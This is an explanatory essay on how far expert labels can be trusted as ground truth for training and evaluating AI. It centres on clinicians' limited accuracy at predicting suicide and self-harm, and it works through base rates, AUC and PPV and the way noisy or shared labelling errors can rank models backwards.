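# Overseeing AI where experts themselves predict little better than chance

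## Expert labels and when they can be trusted

Companies that build AI systems often ask experts to judge whether an answer is right. Doctors grade medical answers, lawyers grade legal ones, and the company treats those grades as the truth when it trains or tests a model. The grades are about as reliable as the experts' judgment, which is poor in some fields, including the assessment of suicide risk.

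Suppose a person tells a chatbot that they no longer want to be alive. The chatbot responds with some sympathy, asks whether they are safe and gives them a crisis line number. A psychiatrist who reads the exchange marks the reply "unsafe", perhaps because it handed the person off too quickly. A colleague might well have marked it "safe". Nobody knows which of them is right. The person has logged off, and neither psychiatrist will learn what happened next. Even if they did, the outcome might not show whether the reply was good, since a person can be fine after a bad reply or come to harm after a good one.

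The psychiatrist's mark is an expert verdict label, which is an expert's overall judgement of a case or an AI answer. A developer uses this judgement as the correct answer. The main alternative is an outcome label, which records what later happened, such as a suicide attempt within 90 days.

### What developers do with the labels

The labels first matter in training. Raters pick the better of two answers or score answers singly. Engineers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings, and then adjust the chatbot until its answers earn high scores from the reward model. At that stage the reward model scores answers in place of a psychiatrist, including on questions whose answers no psychiatrist ever rated. Developers also use such labels to train safety classifiers, which sort text into safe and unsafe.

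The labels used to train a model may come from very few experts. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which around 1,000 well-chosen examples were enough to fine-tune a model for a specialised task, so a handful of clinicians can shape how a chatbot talks to everyone. It also cites a review of the major papers on training from human feedback. Most of those papers gave no figures for how far the raters agreed.

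Developers use expert verdicts to evaluate models as well as to train them, and OpenAI did both in 2025. It worked with more than 170 mental health experts to teach ChatGPT to recognise distress and steer people towards professional care, as it reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Experts also reviewed more than 1,800 answers and found 39 to 52 percent fewer problematic ones from GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. On suicide-related prompts, the share of answers that followed OpenAI's rules rose from 77 to 91 percent. These figures show a solid improvement by OpenAI's own standard, but they don't measure whether fewer users came to harm.

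Finally, people review systems already in use. Software flags a conversation, and a reviewer reads it and decides whether the chatbot behaved acceptably or whether somebody should step in. A mistake at this stage directly affects the user in that conversation. In training, one wrong label has little effect among thousands of others, but the model learns a mistake that the experts share.

### Three ways to be without an answer

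An expert who judges whether a person will attempt suicide in the next 90 days is making a forecast. Nobody can know the correct answer today, but there will be one in 90 days, so a developer who waits can replace the expert's judgment with an outcome label.

A diagnosis differs from a prediction because it concerns a fact that already exists but is hard to see. A patient either has an infection or doesn't, and a user either has made a plan to end their life or hasn't, whatever they type. A further test, a longer interview or a specialist helps answer such questions, but waiting may not help much.

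No test exists for the quality of a chatbot's reply, and there is no set date when it will become known. Jafari and colleagues note that the consequences of a reply can unfold over months or years, and that the same words may help one user and harm another because of things the rater can't observe. A company could run a trial that gives half its users warmer replies and half more directive ones, then compare the outcomes. This would measure the average effect of a style, but not whether a particular reply was right for a particular person, which is partly a question of values. The psychiatrists whom Jafari and colleagues asked to rate chatbot answers often disagreed, partly because they had different ideas of what a chatbot should do in such a conversation.

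A psychiatrist who marks a chatbot's reply "unsafe" may mean that the user was likely to attempt suicide, that the user was already in crisis and the chatbot missed it, or just that the tone was wrong. A developer who sees only the label can't tell whether to wait for an outcome, gather more information about the user, or work out what a good reply should look like.

### When intuition deserves trust

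The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had built his career on experiments in which expert intuition failed. Gary Klein, also a psychologist, had studied commanders of firefighting crews, who made good decisions under pressure, usually without comparing options. The two expected to disagree about expert intuition but found that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they concluded that skilled intuition is a form of recognition and that it needs two things. The environment has to offer valid cues, meaning signs the expert can see that have a stable link to what is true or about to happen. The expert also needs a proper chance to learn those cues, through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

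Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some can tell that an infant is developing a dangerous infection before the blood test comes back positive, and researchers who questioned them closely about particular incidents uncovered cues that were not yet in the medical literature. Nurses also soon learn from the infant's condition whether they were right. Stock pickers are at the other extreme, since any public information that predicted a share's price would already be in the price. Cues can be valid without being certain. Poker, for example, counts as a high-validity game because good play reliably improves the odds, even though good players lose many hands.

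The cues for predicting suicide are weak. Many people feel hopeless, and most of them never attempt suicide. Suicide is also uncommon, and Kahneman and Klein treat a low base rate (the share of a population in which the event occurs) as a separate source of low validity. They give the example of a loan officer trying to identify the few borrowers who will default. A chatbot has less information than a clinician who sees the patient in person. OpenAI writes that the warning signs in chat can be "subtle, spread across messages, or buried within otherwise ordinary conversations". A statistical rule can still get a little accuracy from weak cues because, unlike people, it applies them the same way every time.

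Clinicians who assess suicide risk also get poor feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe the feedback that psychotherapists and some other professionals get on their failed long-term judgements as "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous", and all three words apply to suicide risk. Suppose a clinician assesses 300 patients a year and 2 percent of them attempt suicide within 90 days. That gives her six cases to learn from, or fewer if she doesn't hear about patients who went elsewhere for treatment. Her own actions also make the outcomes harder to interpret. If she judges a patient to be at high risk and admits him to hospital, and he makes no attempt, she can't tell whether she was wrong or the admission worked.

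Experts can even learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein borrow the case of an early 20th-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, so his predictions kept coming true because he was spreading the infection himself.

The two conditions are also linked. Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience gives accurate feedback only where the task is itself predictable. So a hospital could promptly tell its psychiatrists how every patient fared and still not make them good forecasters, because the feedback would mostly be noise.

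Asking experts how sure they are doesn't make their labels more trustworthy. As an officer in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and formed a strong sense of how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt certain about each new candidate. He later named this the illusion of validity.

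A psychiatrist may be very good at noticing that a patient's thinking has become disordered but poor at predicting what the patient will do months later. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill fractionated expertise and think it is normal in a profession. They cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that sorted occupations by how well their experienced members perform. The review put psychiatrists and clinical psychologists on the weak list, along with stockbrokers and court judges. Physicians and nurses were on both the strong and weak lists because they were skilled at only some of their tasks. A meta-analysis cited by Jafari and colleagues found that clinical judgement of suicide risk was only marginally better than chance. Rating a chatbot's replies is a new task, and raters usually get no feedback on how well they do it.

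### A field with an answer key

When a diagnostic case has a known answer, both AI and physicians can be scored against it. On 22 October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science*, announced in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), that compared its diagnostic system MAI-DxO with physicians on simulated cases. One set consisted of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had printed a final diagnosis for each. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the AI reached the expected diagnosis in 83 percent of these cases, while physicians did so in 36 percent with textbooks and online references and 22 percent without them. It also reports that the AI scored 80 percent and the physicians 47 percent on a second set of more typical emergency department cases.

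*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) described the method in an earlier version of the work. A case opens with two or three sentences about the patient. The physician or the AI then asks questions and orders tests, and a language model that holds the full case file reveals findings only on request. The physician or the AI finally commits to one diagnosis, which another model compares with the published one on a five-point scale. A score of four or five counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would stay largely the same.

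Scoring still requires judgement, because somebody has to decide whether "bacterial endocarditis" is close enough to a longer name for the same heart infection. But that is a much narrower question than what is wrong with the patient, and physicians and the scoring model mostly agreed on it. Physicians at Microsoft graded 112 of the diagnoses themselves, half from the AI and half from humans, and differed from the model on only five. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.70 for the AI's diagnoses and 0.87 for the humans'.

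The journal's diagnoses also made it possible to discover that the AI was better than the doctors. If Microsoft had graded against one typical generalist's diagnoses instead, a system that got every case right would have scored only 36 percent, because it would have agreed with the generalist only on the cases the generalist got right.

There are fair objections to the comparison. Microsoft tested individual generalists, whereas cases this hard normally go to specialists or teams, and a simulation can't show whether patients would fare better. Microsoft plans a hospital study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. These objections affect how much the AI's lead over physicians matters in practice, but not the scoring, which held both sides to the same answers. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports a similar result from another test with known diagnoses,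 in which an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67 percent of emergency cases, against 55 percent for physicians.

### The basic measures

Seven measures are common in research on prediction and expert judgement. The first four examples below use the same invented group of 10,000 patients, of whom 200 attempt suicide within 90 days. A tool flags 1,080 of the patients, including 100 of the 200 who attempt suicide.

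| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of a population in which the event occurs | 200 of 10,000 patients: 2% |
| Sensitivity | Share of people with the event whom the tool flagged | 100 of 200: 50% |
| Specificity | Share of people without the event whom the tool did not flag | 8,820 of 9,800: 90% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of flagged people in whom the event occurs | 100 of 1,080: about 9% |
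| AUC | Chance that the tool ranks a randomly chosen person with the event above one without it; 0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect | Correct order in 70 of 100 such pairs: 0.70 |
| Calibration | Agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies | Of 300 patients given a 5% risk, 15 make an attempt |
| Inter-rater reliability | How far different raters give the same case the same score, often measured by the intraclass correlation (ICC) | ICC of 0.30: real differences between cases account for 30% of the variation in scores |

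The table omits plain accuracy because it is nearly useless for rare events. A tool that never flagged anyone in this group would be correct for 98 percent of the patients but would miss every suicide attempt.

Most of the bad surprises come from positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flags that are correct, because it depends heavily on the base rate. Becker's Behavioral Health reports in *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails* that OpenAI estimates 0.07 to 0.15 percent of weekly users have the kind of mental-health conversation it was working on. At the higher figure, a million users would include 1,500 such people. An excellent detector, with 90 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity, would flag 1,350 of them and 9,985 other users, giving a PPV of about 12 percent. On a test set in which half the conversations are of this kind, the same detector would have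 a PPV of 99 percent. Developers have good reason to fill their tests with high-risk prompts, which would otherwise be rare, but a PPV from such a test doesn't carry over to the live system.

All the patients in Microsoft's 304 journal cases were ill, so Nori and colleagues could not measure their system's specificity, the share of healthy people it would correctly identify as healthy.

A tool can also be well calibrated and still be useless. One that gave each of the 10,000 patients a risk of exactly 2 percent would be perfectly calibrated, but its AUC would be 0.5, so it would not help anyone decide whom to see first.

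Jafari and colleagues use a common set of cut-offs for the ICC: below 0.40 is poor, 0.40 to 0.59 fair, 0.60 to 0.74 good, and 0.75 or more excellent. A low value means that a label depends heavily on who gave it. Labels with a high value can still be wrong, because experts who trained in the same places and read the same textbooks can make the same mistakes.

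## How well clinicians and other experts predict

Clinicians who assess suicide risk have weak cues and poor feedback to learn from, so they probably predict it poorly. Researchers have measured their accuracy, and the popular summary that experts do barely better than chance is about right for some groups of patients and some measures of accuracy, but wrong for others. The study that people often cite for this claim didn't test experts.

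### Fifty years of risk factors

*Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017) combined 365 studies from the previous 50 years. Each study recorded possible risk factors in a group of people, such as depression, a past attempt or a stressful event, then followed them to see who later thought about, attempted or died by suicide. The studies gave 3,428 estimates of how well a risk factor predicted an outcome. Prediction was "only slightly better than chance" for every outcome, and it hadn't improved in 50 years.

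*Development and validation of the Durham Risk Score for estimating suicide attempt*, which cites the review, reports an average odds ratio of 1.5 for suicide attempts. An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in people who have a risk factor with the odds in people who don't, so a value of 1 means the factor doesn't help predict the event. No category of risk factor had an AUC above 0.61 for attempts.

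These numbers mostly describe single factors, because most studies "have looked at one factor at a time," as the review's senior author, Matthew Nock, said in the Harvard Gazette's *What do we know about suicide?* (2016). The average study ran for nearly ten years, whereas a clinician weighs many factors together and usually wants to know about the next few days or weeks. Teismann, Janssen and Heering (2026), in *Suicide risk assessment*, conclude that the review has limited significance for clinical practice, because no therapist would base an assessment on one or two factors. According to Woodford, Spittal and colleagues, in *Accuracy of Clinician Predictions of Future Self-Harm*, neither this review nor six similar ones included any studies of clinicians predicting unaided.

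The American Psychological Association nevertheless presented the review as a finding about experts. Its press release, reprinted as Social Work Today's *After Decades of Research, Science Is No Better Able to Predict Suicidal* (2016), opened by calling "Experts' ability to predict" a suicide attempt no better than chance. Franklin added that an expert's in-depth assessment would be as accurate as a coin flip. He may have meant that an expert who relies on poor risk factors can't do much better than the factors themselves. That is a reasonable guess, but checking it requires collecting clinicians' predictions and comparing them with what happens to the patients.

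### Clinicians' own predictions

Woodford and colleagues looked for studies in which clinicians had sorted patients into risk groups by their own judgement, without a scale or checklist, and researchers had later recorded who harmed themselves. Self-harm here means deliberate injury to oneself, whatever the purpose, so it is broader and more common than attempted suicide. They found only five papers and a thesis, which together contained eight evaluations and 22,499 predictions. Most patients had come to an emergency department, and follow-up lasted between one month and two years.

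The clinicians gave a high-risk rating to 31 percent of the patients who went on to harm themselves again (sensitivity) and a low-risk rating to 85 percent of those who didn't (specificity). Of the patients rated high risk, 22 percent harmed themselves again, compared with 11 percent of those rated low risk and about 14 percent of all patients. The rating therefore gave some information about risk, but a doctor would already know most of it just from knowing that the patient had come to hospital after self-harm.

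Sensitivity differed widely between hospitals, which the pooled figure doesn't show. One British evaluation, which supplies more than a third of all the predictions, counted visits instead of people and treated medium risk as high. By that definition, two thirds of its visits were high risk, and they included 85 percent of the visits that were followed by repeat self-harm. In the other seven evaluations combined, clinicians rated about 14 percent of patients high risk and identified only a quarter of those who later harmed themselves. Sensitivity therefore depended heavily on how readily clinicians rated someone high risk. PPV was similar in almost every evaluation, and the pooled figure is 22 percent with or without the British one.

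*Prediction of Suicide Attempts Using Clinician Assessment, Patient Self-report, and Electronic Health Records* (Nock, Millner and colleagues, 2022) compared three sources of information about 1,818 people who came to the emergency department of Massachusetts General Hospital with psychiatric problems. The treating clinician estimated, in steps of 10 percentage points, how likely the patient was to attempt suicide within one month and within six months. Patients spent about 25 minutes on a tablet questionnaire about their history, symptoms and past suicidal behaviour. An algorithm calculated another estimate from their medical records. The researchers then followed the patients through surveys and records, and estimated that 12.9 percent attempted suicide within one month and 22 percent within six.

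The clinicians' answers gave an AUC of 0.67 at one month and 0.60 at six months. The medical records gave 0.71 and 0.65, and the patients' questionnaires 0.76 and 0.77. Adding the clinicians' answers to the questionnaires barely changed the result, but adding them to the medical records raised the one-month AUC from 0.71 to 0.75, so the clinicians had noticed something that wasn't in the records.

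The comparison shows that patients could supply useful information that the clinicians' answers lacked, but not that patients forecast better than doctors. The clinicians filled in a brief survey, the patients answered at least 67 questions, and a statistical model turned each group's answers into a prediction. The 0.67 is therefore the score of a model built on several of the clinicians' answers, including how confident they were. The clinicians also had to say what would happen if the patient went untreated, whereas many patients presumably did get treatment.

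*Using Machine Learning Models to Improve Clinicians' Assessments of Suicide Risk* (Nonacs, 2025) summarises a newer and much larger study, led by Kate Bentley, of clinicians' ratings in ordinary practice. It covered 89,957 patients and 2,577 clinicians at 12 hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. After a structured interview, each clinician rated the patient's suicide risk as minimal, low, moderate or high. The researchers then checked for emergency visits over the next 90 days that were coded as suicide attempts. The ratings had an AUC of 0.77 for outpatients, 0.64 for inpatients and 0.60 in emergency departments.

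The difference between settings probably has more to do with the patients than with the skill of the staff. Outpatients range from people with mild anxiety to people in serious danger, and it is fairly easy to rank two people who differ that much. Emergency patients have more in common, which makes them harder to rank. Corke, Mullin and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models*, found a similar pattern in statistical models, which predicted less well among people who had already harmed themselves. Past self-harm was the most common variable in those models, and it can't help distinguish between patients who have all harmed themselves.

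Corke and colleagues are also the best source on suicide deaths, rather than attempts. They pooled 102 ways of predicting suicide, from clinical judgement to machine learning, in studies covering 20 million people and 106,902 suicides. The odds ratio between the higher-risk and lower-risk groups was 7.7 for all methods combined and 4.7 for clinical judgement. But only ten of the samples used clinical judgement, and its odds ratio could plausibly be from 2.1 to 10.9, so the gap may be due to chance. The comparison also favours the models, because researchers fitted them to records in which they already knew who had died, and such models usually do worse on new patients.

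### Is that "barely better than chance"?

Guessing gives a different score on each measure, so the claim that experts predict little better than chance has to be checked separately for each one. *Predicting future suicide*, by Randall, Sareen and colleagues, is a useful case because it covers both suicide attempts and deaths after 5,376 psychiatric consultations in two Winnipeg emergency departments.

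| Source | What clinicians predicted | Result | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodford and colleagues | Self-harm, mostly in emergency patients | PPV 22% | About 14% |
| Nock and colleagues | Suicide attempt, emergency patients | AUC 0.67 at one month, 0.60 at six | 0.5 |
| Nonacs | Suicide attempt within 90 days | AUC 0.77 (outpatients), 0.64 (inpatients), 0.60 (emergency) | 0.5 |
| Randall and colleagues | Attempt or death, emergency patients | AUC 0.73 for attempts, 0.55 for deaths | 0.5 |
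| Corke and colleagues | Death by suicide, many settings | Odds ratio 4.7 | 1 |

"Barely better than chance" fairly describes an AUC of 0.60. It also fits the Winnipeg figure for deaths, although so few people died that the true value could be from 0.36 to 0.73. It doesn't fit the outpatient ratings or the Winnipeg figure for attempts well. An odds ratio of 4.7 is a strong association by medical research standards.

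Clinicians predict suicide risk better than chance. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Developing a Clinical Tool to Predict Suicide Risk* says they do not, but Nock and colleagues studied that hospital's own emergency clinicians and found that they did better than guessing. In Bentley's study, even the weakest setting had an AUC reliably above 0.5.

Clinicians are less accurate, though, than the useless rule of calling every patient low risk. Of the predictions that Woodford and colleagues collected, the clinicians got 66 percent right, and the rule would have got 86 percent right.

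Ratings can also beat chance and still be too weak to guide treatment. A hospital needs to know whether a high rating justifies treating one patient differently from another, and that depends on how common the outcome is.

### Ten thousand discharged patients

Psychiatric patients' risk of suicide is among its highest in the months after they leave the hospital. Psychiatric News (2017) reports a meta-analysis of 100 studies in which 484 of every 100,000 discharged patients died by suicide per year, 44 times the global rate.

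Suppose somebody sorts those 10,000 patients into high and low risk with the average sensitivity (44 percent) and specificity (84 percent) that Corke and colleagues found. These averages cover every kind of prediction, not just clinicians', but they correspond to an odds ratio of about 4, which is close to the figure for clinical judgement. The example is therefore a reasonable guide to what a clinician could achieve.

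A high rating goes to 22 (44 percent) of the 50 patients who will die and to 1,592 (16 percent) of the 9,950 who won't.

| | Die by suicide within a year | Survive | Total | Share who die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 22 | 1,592 | 1,614 | 1.4% |
| Low risk | 28 | 8,358 | 8,386 | 0.3% |
| All patients | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 | 0.5% |

Patients in the high-risk group are four times as likely to die within the year as patients in the low-risk group. Yet nearly 99 percent of high-risk patients survive, and more than half of the deaths are in the low-risk group, which is five times as large. A hospital that reserved its follow-up care for high-risk patients would give it to 1,592 people who were going to survive anyway and withhold it from 28 who were going to die.

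*Doctors, suicide and mental illness* describes a treatment programme for doctors that rates every patient's risk at the first assessment and reviews it later. Of 21 doctors in the programme who died, 16 had a low risk rating.

A slightly better judge wouldn't solve the problem. For half of the high ratings to be correct, a judge who foresaw the same 22 deaths would have to cut false alarms from 1,592 to 22, which means a specificity of 99.8 percent.

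Predictions over shorter periods produce more false alarms for each correct warning, and clinicians usually care about short periods. A doctor deciding whether to admit somebody is worried about tonight or this week. Teismann and colleagues calculated the effect for discharged patients, using a sensitivity of 56 percent and a specificity of 79 percent. They found about 77 false alarms for each correct warning over a year, about 660 over the first week, and about 4,600 over a single day.

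These figures are calculated, not observed, and they assume that clinicians predict equally well over every time scale. That may be too pessimistic, because someone about to act may show signs that were absent months earlier. In the study by Nock and colleagues, clinicians did somewhat better at one month than at six, although the difference could be noise. But no plausible gain in skill would offset a base rate that falls from 1 in 200 over a year to less than 1 in 10,000 over a day.

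In Scientific American's *Suicide Risk Assessment Doesn't Work*, the psychiatrists Declan Murray and Patrick Devitt imagine a man who begs a doctor on a Friday afternoon to admit his suicidal wife. They estimate a 99.9 percent chance that she will be alive on Monday, whatever the doctor does. They would still look for the cause of her distress and treat it. But if she is alive on Monday, the doctor will learn almost nothing from that about whether the decision was sound.

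### Why prediction is hard

Teismann and colleagues consider the low base rate the main reason that suicide prediction fails. They describe a study that followed more than 80,000 people for four years after they filled in a depression questionnaire. Among those who reported no thoughts of death or self-harm, 1 in 3,000 died by suicide, compared with 10 in 3,000 among those who reported such thoughts nearly every day. A tenfold increase is a very strong signal by the usual standards, but 99.7 percent of the people who reported these thoughts nearly every day didn't die by suicide.

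Rarity explains the low PPV, but something else must explain the low AUC, which is calculated by comparing people in pairs and so doesn't depend on how common the event is. In the study by Nock and colleagues, more than a fifth of the patients attempted suicide within six months, yet the clinicians' answers still did poorly at ranking patients by risk.

One reason clinicians predict poorly is that patients conceal suicidal thoughts. Teismann and colleagues cite research in which roughly half or more of suicidal people hadn't told anyone. Clinicians can't consider thoughts they don't know about, and patients who fear being locked up have a reason to hide them. This may be part of why the tablet questionnaire did so well, since some people will enter on a tablet what they won't tell a doctor. Nock and colleagues didn't test that explanation, and the questionnaire also asked more questions.

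Suicidal thoughts also come and go. They can change sharply in strength, and people can act soon after deciding to, so even a careful assessment may be out of date within days. Some people have no such thoughts to report when they are interviewed. In studies that Teismann and colleagues cite, between 11 and 17 percent of people said they had had neither suicidal thoughts nor a plan before their attempt.

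Treatment can also make a correct warning look like a false alarm by preventing the predicted harm. In trials of the most effective kind of talking therapy, 31 percent of treated patients harmed themselves again, against 41 percent of the others. Woodford and colleagues estimated that even if every high-risk patient had attended that therapy, the PPV would have been only about 32 percent without treatment, instead of 22. In practice, many patients never attend their appointments. Treatment can therefore account for some of the false alarms but not most of them. The effect of hospital admission is harder to judge, because no randomised trial has tested whether it prevents suicide.

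Some of the uncertainty may be impossible to remove because a person's life in the coming months depends on events that haven't happened yet, such as a job loss or a friend's phone call at the right moment. Large, Galletly and colleagues (2017), in *Known unknowns and unknown unknowns in suicide risk assessment*, doubt that any combination of risk factors will ever predict suicide usefully. Machine learning hasn't yet proved them wrong. Scimex's *AI tools fall short in predicting suicide, study finds* (2025) reports that an analysis of 53 studies found it too inaccurate for screening. Still, clinicians haven't reached whatever limit there is, since predictions based on the patients' questionnaires were a good deal more accurate than theirs.

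### Politics, violence and lies

Experts in some other fields do about as badly. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). A typical question offered three possible futures, such as an increase, a decrease or little change, and the expert gave a probability for each. On average, the experts did about as well as someone who gave all three the same probability. They did worse than simple statistical rules that projected recent trends forward, and specialists were hardly better than well-informed people from other specialties. They clearly beat a group of undergraduates, however. In later forecasting tournaments, where most questions closed within months and everyone saw their scores, Tetlock and his colleagues found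 some people who forecast well year after year.

To judge who will reoffend, courts and parole boards often ask psychiatrists whether someone is dangerous. The closest parallel to suicide assessment is *The Accuracy of Predictions of Violence to Others* (Lidz, Mulvey and Gardner, 1993), which followed patients from a psychiatric emergency department for six months and counted violence whether or not it led to an arrest. Of the patients whom clinicians had expected to be violent, 53 percent were, compared with 36 percent of a matched group who had not raised that concern. The clinicians did better than chance with men but not with women.

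Clinicians were hardly more skilful at predicting violence than self-harm, although their PPV was 53 percent for violence and 22 percent for self-harm. If a patient can only be rated "high" or "low", the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.59 for the violence study and 0.58 for the pooled studies of self-harm. The PPV was higher for violence because violence was so common among the patients in that study.

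Lie detection differs from both because the answer already exists when the expert makes the judgement. But Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled experiments with more than 24,000 participants in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006) and found that people told lies from truths 54 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Police officers, judges and psychiatrists were no better than students. Experts can do much better when they have evidence to check a story against. Maria Hartwig and colleagues (2006) taught Swedish police trainees to hold back what they knew about a mock theft and ask questions whose answers they could compare with the evidence. These trainees judged 85 percent of suspects correctly, compared with 56 percent for trainees who hadn't been taught the technique.

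### The "54 percent" figure

Psychiatrists sometimes say that experts are 54 percent accurate at predicting suicide. The figure's origin is unclear, and none of the studies of clinicians described above reports it as an accuracy.

The 54 percent figure in the claim about psychiatrists has a few possible sources, though nothing connects any of them to the claim. Randall and colleagues' Winnipeg study reported an AUC of 0.546 for deaths, which someone could have shortened to 54 percent. Franklin and Ribeiro, in a commentary on their review, wrote that guessing gives about 50 percent accuracy and that no known risk factor gets much above 60, so a number in between would sound right to anyone who remembered the gist. The figure may also have come from research on lie detection, where 54 percent is the standard result.

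The 54 percent figure can't be right for suicide if it means the share of predictions that are correct. Among the 10,000 discharged patients in the example, the imperfect ratings are correct for 84 percent, and calling everybody low risk is correct for 99.5 percent. An accuracy of 54 percent is close to guessing only when about half of the cases are positive, as in a typical lie detection experiment. Anyone who quotes the figure for suicide probably means an AUC of 0.54, which is lower than most AUCs that researchers have measured for clinicians.

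## What wrong labels do to training and testing

Clinicians' ratings of suicide risk beat chance, but a developer who uses them as correct answers will have many wrong labels. Random errors make it harder to tell which model is better and slow training down, though enough data can make up for both. Systematic errors are worse because they can make a better model score lower than a worse one, and a model trained on them learns to repeat them.

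### Random mistakes in a test

Take a test with two possible answers, such as "high risk" and "low risk". Each label is right with probability p, the model is right with probability q, and the two make their mistakes independently. The model agrees with the label when both are right. It also agrees when both are wrong, because there is only one wrong answer to give. So:

measured accuracy = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

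In the studies of self-harm that Woodford and colleagues pooled, clinicians had a sensitivity of 31 percent and a specificity of 85 percent. If half the patients in a test set went on to harm themselves, clinicians would label 58 percent of the patients correctly, the average of the two figures. A perfect model scored against those labels would get only 58 percent. A model that is correct for 90 percent of patients would get 56.4 percent, and one that is correct for 80 percent would get 54.8 percent.

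The real gap between those last two models is 10 points, but the measured gap is only 1.6. The formula multiplies every gap by 2p − 1, which is 0.16 here and would be zero if the labels were coin flips. The number of test cases needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of the measured gap, so these labels require about 39 times as many cases (1/0.16²). A comparison that takes 200 patients with correct labels would take about 7,800 with these.

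If the mistakes are independent, they do no further damage. The better model still scores higher on average, and a developer who knows p can recover a model's true accuracy by subtracting 1 − p from its score and dividing by 2p − 1. For the first model, this gives (0.564 − 0.42) / 0.16 = 0.9.

### A test that ranks models backwards

Mistakes are rarely independent, though, because most patients don't harm themselves again, and both clinicians and models are more accurate on those patients. Suppose 120 of 1,000 patients will repeat self-harm, and clinicians with the same sensitivity and specificity label all 1,000.

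| | Clinicians flag | Clinicians don't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will repeat self-harm | 37 | 83 | 120 |
| Won't repeat | 132 | 748 | 880 |
| Total | 169 | 831 | 1,000 |

A perfect predictor flags the 120 patients in the first row. It agrees with the clinicians about 37 of those and about the 748 patients whom neither flags, so it scores 78.5 percent. A model that flags nobody agrees with the clinicians about all 831 patients they didn't flag, so it scores 83.1 percent.

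| Model | True accuracy | Score against the clinicians' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor | 100% | 78.5% |
| Flags nobody | 88% | 83.1% |
| Copies the clinicians | 78.5% | 100% |

The test ranks the three models in exactly the wrong order. A bigger test set wouldn't help, because the percentages would be the same with a million patients.

Averaging sensitivity and specificity is better than counting correct answers, but it helps only a little. It correctly ranks the perfect predictor, at 56 percent, above the model that flags nobody, at 50 percent, yet the copy still scores 100 percent.

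### Scoring by how far experts agree

A developer who has only expert labels can't tell which ones are wrong, but can find out which are disputed by asking several experts about the same case. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses these disagreements to calculate the score to expect from a competent expert. It treats each expert's answer as the flip of a biased coin. If 60 percent of experts give the majority answer on a case, the next expert has a 60 percent chance of giving it too, so the expected accuracy on such cases is 60 percent. On 100 of them, an expert has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of scoring 80 percent or more. If 90 percent of experts agree on each case, that chance is 99 percent.

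They checked this on 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists had labelled each image for a range of findings, and the majority answer counted as correct. Three other radiologists had read the same images. Where the first five had split three to two, the other three matched the majority 63 percent of the time on average, close to the predicted 60 percent. Where all five had agreed, the other three matched them 95 percent of the time.

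The disputed images also made AI look better than it was. One task was to say whether an X-ray showed a support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker. On the images that had split the five radiologists, Google's Gemini 3 scored 62 percent and the three radiologists scored 67. On the unanimous images, Gemini 3 scored 72 percent and the three radiologists scored 98. Disputed labels could even reverse a comparison between two models. The older Gemini 2.5 did better than Gemini 3 on the disputed images but worse on the unanimous ones.

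Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several labels for each case and reporting scores separately for each level of agreement. For questions with two answers, they advise against relying on the overall score alone when it is below 80 percent. This advice is sensible and takes little work to follow once the extra labels exist, but it works badly for rare conditions, which leave few unanimous positive cases to test on. The five radiologists agreed on 162 images for enlarged hearts, but only about six of those showed one, so the large gap between Gemini 3 and the radiologists on that finding is uncertain.

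The bigger limitation of these figures is that they measure agreement with a majority, not with the truth. A model can exceed the 60 percent expected of one more typical expert, since a model that always predicted the majority answer would score 100 percent even on the disputed images. But the majority can be wrong. For example, five clinicians might all rate a man as low risk because he calmly hides his suicidal thoughts, and scoring by agreement would then rank his case among the most trustworthy.

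### Random and shared mistakes in training

Training can be more forgiving than testing, because a model learns from the average of many labels. Suppose again that clinicians flag 31 percent of the patients who will repeat self-harm and 15 percent of the others, and that within each group it is pure luck who gets flagged. Among patients whose true risk is r, the share with a flag is:

0.31r + 0.15(1 − r) = 0.15 + 0.16r

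This share rises with r, so a model that learned it exactly would rank every patient correctly, even though none of its training labels was reliable. Because the signal is faint, the model would need dozens of times as many labels as it would if trained on real outcomes. The developer would also have to use the model's ranking rather than its predicted shares. The share never exceeds 31 percent, so a model that simply picked the likelier label would call every patient low risk.

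*Rate or Fate?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning, in which an AI tries out answers and a checker rewards those it accepts. J is the share of right answers that earn a reward minus the share of wrong answers that do. In the paper's mathematical model of training, the AI improves whenever J is above zero, drifts with no overall trend at zero and gets worse below it. A checker as accurate as the pooled clinicians would have a J of 0.31 − 0.15, or 0.16 again, so training on its verdicts would improve the AI, but slowly.

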